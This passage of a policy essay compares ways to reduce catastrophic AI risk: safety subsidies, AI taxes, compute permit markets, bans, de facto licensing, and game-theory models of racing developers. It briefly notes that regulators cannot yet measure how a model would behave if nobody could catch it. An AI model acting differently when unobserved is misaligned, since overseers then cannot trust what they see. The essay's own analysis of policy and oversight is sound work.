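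| Grants and public computing | No | Small experiments do | Sometimes, through expert review | Researchers, and universities if the program is broad |
| Purchase commitments and prizes | Depends on the product | Depends on the product | Yes for devices, no for solved alignment | Winning suppliers |
| Audits and certificates | No | Software tools do, custom audits may not | Procedures yes, safety itself no | Auditors |
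| Secure chips | Ordinary chips, but not risky models | Probably | Yes, by the chip | Security firms, though chipmakers oppose required tracking |

None of the AI items does well on all four. Officials can count chips and test code, but they can't yet measure how a model would behave if nobody could catch it, which is what worries many safety researchers most. Clean energy was easier to verify, because an inspector can see that a solar panel burns no fuel. A data center running a safe model looks the same as one running a dangerous model.

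The items with the most powerful defenders also tend to need public money least. Frontier developers would defend a credit for work they mostly planned to do anyway, while most of the demand for audits and location checks would have to come from a rule requiring them.

### The least careful developer

A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so every clean purchase helps a little. Catastrophic risk from AI may depend mostly on whichever developer takes the least care. Suppose five developers train equally powerful models. Four of them each have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the fifth has a 10 percent chance. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

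1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.90 ≈ 13.5 percent

| Change | Chance of a catastrophe | Total if the figures were tons of pollution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5% | 14 |
| Halve the risk at the four careful developers | 11.8% | 12 |
| Bring the careless developer down to 1% | 4.9% | 5 |
| Halve the risk at all five | 6.9% | 7 |

A voluntary subsidy would probably help the four careful developers most, because companies that already care about safety are the most likely to claim it. Even if the subsidy eliminated their risk, a 10 percent chance would remain. Arbel, the leading advocate of safety incentives, concedes that such incentives may not bring every company up to a high standard.

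The arithmetic would give nearly the same answer for five factories with the same figures, and a government would want to clean up the dirtiest one first. As the last column shows, though, clean energy and AI differ in how competition affects the worst producer. Cheap solar power takes customers from the dirtiest coal plant whether or not the plant's owner cares about the climate. A careful developer's safety research takes customers from a careless one only if customers can see the difference and want to pay for it.

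Large risks also add up differently from pollution. If the fifth developer had a 90 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, halving the risk at the other four would lower the total risk by only 0.2 percentage points, compared with 1.8 points in the first example. By contrast, cutting two tons of carbon dioxide at one factory lowers total emissions by two tons, however much the other factories emit.

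Some public spending could reduce the risk from all five. If research produced a safety method that cost nothing to use and made models easier to sell, even a careless developer would adopt it. Repairing vulnerable software limits the harm any developer's model can do.

The example also assumes that the careless developer is as capable as the rest. If its model were too weak to cause a catastrophe, the total risk would be 3.9 percent, and halving the risk at the other four would cut it to 2.0 percent. Paying the leaders to be more careful would then make good sense, but nobody knows the real figures.

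### Capital, wider use and time

Clean-energy subsidies helped young companies that owed no tax and struggled to borrow, but leading AI developers can raise money easily. Anthropic sold shares to the public in the fall of 2026. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that the company was promoting a potential market of $30 trillion before the sale. Such a company can find money elsewhere, so a subsidy has to change what the company does with its money.

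Making AI safer may also lead people to use it more. If better training halves the chance of an accident per hour of use, and customers respond by using the model three times as much, the number of accidents rises by half. Cheap solar power also encourages people to use more electricity, but the extra solar power burns no coal, whereas extra use of an imperfectly safe model adds some risk.

The third difference is time. Solar modules took more than four decades to become cheap, while some AI developers worry about what could happen in the few months between one model and the next. A subsidy that relies on costs falling slowly could therefore bring them down too late to help.

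### Who would lobby for the money

Frontier developers have the best lobbyists, but a safety credit would be worth little to them because even $35 million would cover less than five hours of Anthropic's operating costs. They would lobby harder for a general computing subsidy, but that is the subsidy most likely to backfire in a race.

Businesses that build products on AI models might be better allies. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that sells access to several competing companies, such as travel agencies with chatbots. When the AI makes a mistake, the agencies' reputations suffer. Safety work by the developer helps all of them, but each agency negotiates its own fee, so the developer doesn't collect the full value and may do too little. The agencies would gain by jointly paying for more safety work. Tsoy suggests that a government could subsidize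 the developer and recover part of the cost by taxing the companies that benefit.

That coalition would want chatbots that don't give bad legal advice, and Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risk by design. The natural supporters of protection against catastrophes are researchers, universities, auditors and security companies. Together they are much smaller than the clean-energy industry was in 2025, when it failed to save its largest credits.

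Opponents of a tax break for some of the world's most valuable companies would include people who dislike all subsidies and people who think AI companies should pay the public. Senator Mark Kelly, for example, wants technology companies to contribute to a fund for workers and infrastructure, and Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for an AI tax, according to Faivre and Cen.

Spending on young technologies may last longer than spending on mature ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Costs Come First in a Reset Climate Agenda* notes that the Inflation Reduction Act's support for newer industries lasted longer than its support for mature technologies. Nuclear fission is an exception, since Congress spared it even though it is older than the solar industry. Still, the pattern suggests that funding for early AI research and prototypes would be safer from repeal than a permanent payment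 to established AI developers.

AI safety may also have an advantage over climate policy with American voters. By one estimate the Federation cites, a ton of carbon dioxide does 4 to 14 times as much damage worldwide as within the United States, so most of the benefit of cutting emissions goes to people in other countries. By contrast, an AI-assisted attack on American hospitals would hurt Americans first.

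### What the votes on data centers suggest

On November 3, 2026, local voters sided against data centers in nearly every ballot measure about them. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

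An article in the energy-policy magazine Resources had already compared these disputes with fights over pipelines and solar farms. Towns that produce coal, oil and gas often continue to support those industries strongly, despite the pollution, because they pay high wages, royalties to landowners and taxes that fund schools. One large solar project in Indiana met serious opposition at first and now pays millions of dollars in property taxes and rent. The article cites an estimate that local opposition had halted or delayed about $156 billion of data-center investment.

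The votes were about buildings rather than safety research, and they took place where opponents had already gotten a measure onto the ballot. Still, they count against any plan that expects AI construction to win support as battery plants were supposed to. A large public computing center for safety research would need power and water too, and its neighbors may not care what the computers are for. A research grant doesn't raise anyone's electricity bill, but it also gives no town a reason to defend it.

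Local payments might help, because they would at least give residents a visible benefit, which a credit on a developer's tax return can't do. A state could tax data centers and use part of the money to lower residents' bills and part to test AI systems. Virginia lawmakers have approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first American tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use.

### Taxes on AI

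A tax can discourage harm, share out profits or pay for oversight. Faivre and Cen find reasons to use AI taxes for all three, but discouraging catastrophic risk is the hardest because officials would have to estimate how likely a disaster was and how much each developer added to the danger. Even for carbon dioxide, which is easy to measure, US government estimates of the damage from one ton have ranged from $1 under President Trump to $190 under President Biden.

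The taxes that are easy to collect are not based on how dangerous an AI model is. Resources suggests a "token tax" on the use of AI models, with some of the revenue going into a permanent public fund like Alaska's. That could spread the gains from AI, but a careful developer would pay the same rate as a careless one. A developer might also treat the tax as an ordinary cost and change nothing.

Taxes look better as a way to pay for oversight. In the 2026 budget year, Congress gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests advanced AI, up to $10 million. Anthropic spends that much in about 75 minutes. A 0.1 percent tax on Anthropic's revenue would raise about $68 million a year at the company's third-quarter 2026 pace, close to the $73 million that the Center's parent agency requested for all its AI work in 2027. Federal tobacco regulation is a precedent, since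 fees on manufacturers help fund it. But Congress could spend the tax money on something else unless it reserved the money for oversight.

A tax also has a procedural advantage over most rules, because the Senate can pass it through budget reconciliation. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 (Parekh 2026, *AI*), but a tax would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. It would be as easy to repeal as the clean-energy credits were.

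### Permits for computing

Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* proposes a system modeled on the European Union's carbon market. A regulator would limit the total computing power available for high-stakes training runs, and developers would buy and sell permits to use it. The EU's market began in 2005. The EU issued too many permits at first and their price crashed, but it later tightened the limit, and emissions from the industries covered have fallen by about 47 percent.

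A developer with better safeguards would need fewer permits for the same training run. Suppose the run requires 100 permits at $1 million each. If independent evaluators gave a careful developer a multiplier of 0.8 and a careless one 2, the careful developer would pay $80 million and the careless one $200 million. The careless developer could save $120 million by matching its rival's safeguards, which is a much stronger incentive than most proposed credits.

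AI permits need the multiplier because, in Christoph's words, "Compute is not harm." Carbon trading works because it doesn't matter which factory emits a ton. Without the multiplier, the developer willing to pay the most could buy all the AI permits, even if it was also the most dangerous. But to set the multiplier, evaluators would have to judge how safe a developer was, which even evaluators inside the leading companies still struggle to do. Christoph also warns that developers could split a large training run into smaller ones to avoid the rules, and that governments could use the monitoring for surveillance.

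The overall limit would work even if the multipliers were poor. It would cover every developer within the regulator's reach, including one that would never seek a subsidy. But the regulator would have to keep lowering the limit as training methods improved.

### Speed limits, bans and licenses

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for developers to slow down. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports that other major developers supported the idea, but policymakers' reactions were mixed. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would require frontier developers to have risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators working inside each company, and would let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help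 build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes the waiting period as a speed limit meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Anthropic has voluntarily begun to follow a weaker version. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's waiting period is 14 days and that the company has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic has accepted this delay, a form of safety tax, without a subsidy. Investors did not seem to mind, since its share price rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, though one day's trading is weak evidence.

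Critics distrust the company behind the proposal. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself, especially when guided by a company that is winning the race. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture," meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. A rule that favors its sponsor could still reduce risk, and this one would apply equally to the careless developer in the earlier example and the careful ones.

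The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go much further. It would outlaw AI far more capable than people and systems that show certain warning signs, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason objects in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would reach systems already in use. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement alone, as a priority for the next Congress. A ban would bind even careless developers, but it would also give up any benefits of the banned systems, and it would not bind developers abroad without an international agreement.

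The Trump administration has restricted some models without a new law. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary system that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and said it did not create a licensing requirement. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice.

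The government can use such power within days, even on a developer that no subsidy would persuade. But developers can't plan around standards they haven't seen. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing system. Without published standards, outsiders can't tell whether officials are blocking dangerous models or punishing companies they dislike.

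### Formal comparisons

Economists and game theorists have compared these approaches in simplified models. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, imagine two developers racing for a large prize. A developer that ignores safety moves *s* times as fast as a careful one, but has a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out its gains. When the prize is large, two thresholds matter:

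both do better if both are careful: p > 1 − 1/s

competition leads them to be careful: p > 1 − 1/(3s)

The 3 appears because a careless developer wins the whole prize against a careful rival, but only half of it against another careless one. If carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between those thresholds, both developers would do better if both were careful, but competition pushes them toward carelessness.

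Han and colleagues then let careful developers punish a careless rival by slowing it down or reward a careful one by speeding it up, though doing either slows their own work. In the middle range of risk, punishment usually works at least as well as reward. Below 33 percent, where the risk is worth taking, strong punishment suppresses useful innovation, while rewards do not. They conclude that rewards are safer when nobody knows how high the risk is, and that punishment may work better once the risk is clearly high.

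This result depends heavily on the assumption that a disaster hurts only the developer that took the risk. If it also hurts everyone else, society should want developers to take care at lower levels of risk, and punishment goes too far in fewer cases. Rewards in this model also make careful developers faster, which a grant for safety research might not do. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) describes a later version that punishes only developers that break a voluntary promise, which greatly reduces unsafe behavior without suppressing useful innovation. A government could combine reward and punishment by paying developers to make promises it can enforce, although the most careless developer might not sign.

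*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) examines a different problem: developers may be more optimistic about risk than the public. Suppose a product would earn $50 million, and the public thinks it has a 10 percent chance of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million, so the product shouldn't go on sale. If the developer thinks the chance is only 1 percent, it expects to pay $10 million in damages and releases the product, even though the law makes it pay for all the harm.

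A tax based on the public's estimate could correct this in principle. But to get the right amount of early testing, the government would also have to know what the developer believes, and the developer has reason to misreport its beliefs to lower its tax. Guerreiro and colleagues find that a rule works better. If the risk is uncertain, the regulator first allows only a limited test, then uses the results to approve or forbid a full release. They add in a footnote that a large enough subsidy, paid only to developers that choose the right size of test, could achieve the same result. This subsidy would still be a kind of rule, because the regulator would have to work out the right size and check that developers used it.

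Their model has only one developer, so it leaves out racing between developers. It also assumes that the developer can withdraw a product after a bad test, which isn't possible if someone has stolen the AI model or the developer has published it.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how quickly different industries should adopt a powerful new technology that might turn out to be harmful. Some industries won't be able to stop using it if a disaster occurs. Waiting is useful because each year without a disaster makes one less likely. Companies adopt too early because they ignore harm to others, and a tax in each industry can correct this:

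tax = chance of a disaster × yearly rate at which it would arrive × chance of being unable to stop × yearly harm to others ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

The illustrative calculation assumes a 20 percent chance of a disaster, a 5 percent yearly rate, a 50 percent chance of being unable to stop, a 4 percent discount rate and 2.6 percent growth. If the yearly harm to others equaled the industry's entire output, the tax would be about 36 percent of that output. With 3.8 percent growth, the tax would rise to 250 percent, effectively a ban. Faster progress calls for a higher tax because a more capable technology can do more harm.

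A single tax rate for every industry often can't produce the best result, because the most harmful uses may also be the most profitable. Combining a general tax with a temporary ban in the most dangerous industries works better than either alone. But Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed no matter how many industries use the technology. If people learned more from early use, a strict delay would be less attractive.

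In Tsoy's model, fines and audits increase safety spending but reduce profits, while subsidies increase both but cost public money. It is the only one of the four models that includes spillovers, meaning that one developer's safety work benefits many companies. Spillovers are the reason to pay for research, so the other three models don't test the best argument for subsidies. They do suggest that paying developers is a poor substitute for rules when the danger is high and developers underestimate it.

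### Whether subsidies "foreclose nothing"

Arbel writes that incentives for safety "foreclose nothing" and would prepare the way for later regulation. Researchers could use the money to develop better tests, and methods that became common could help courts decide what counts as reasonable care. Volvo introduced its seat belts nine years before federal law required belts in new cars, so voluntary improvement need not prevent a later rule. But the law was needed to reach manufacturers that had not followed Volvo.

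Arbel also points to the nuclear industry, which set up its own safety body after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, before regulators wrote the same norms into their rules. But that body worked alongside a federal regulator with the power to shut down plants, so the example is weak evidence that incentives alone work.

One of Arbel's own proposals, the AI Safety Charter, would offer companies "streamlined regulatory compliance," or less oversight, in exchange for good behavior. This may be a fair bargain, but a company that qualified would have reason to defend its lighter oversight later, even if new evidence showed that it needed closer supervision.

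Subsidies could also displace rules less directly. A legislature that has just passed a safety credit can say it has dealt with the problem. Companies that receive money for a voluntary practice may oppose making it compulsory, since a government has less reason to pay for something the law already requires. American clean-energy companies didn't come to accept stricter pollution rules, though the credits may not be the reason.

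In April 2026, Arbel argued for starting with incentives partly because mandates seemed to have little support in Washington. Within three months, the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and Illinois had required annual audits. Neither step depended on a safety subsidy. Congress still hasn't passed a general law on frontier AI, so incentives may still be easier to pass there. But waiting for subsidies to build support for rules before introducing them now looks less necessary than it did in April.

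A legislature could reduce the danger of displacement by putting the payment and the rule in the same law. For example, it could pay for better safety tests for three years, then require every frontier developer to pass them, with an independent agency deciding whether the tests were good enough. Developers would have a reason to help improve the tests, and a careless developer would know when passing them would become mandatory. But developers would also have a reason to lobby for easy tests or a later deadline, so the law would need to specify what happens if the tests aren't ready in time.
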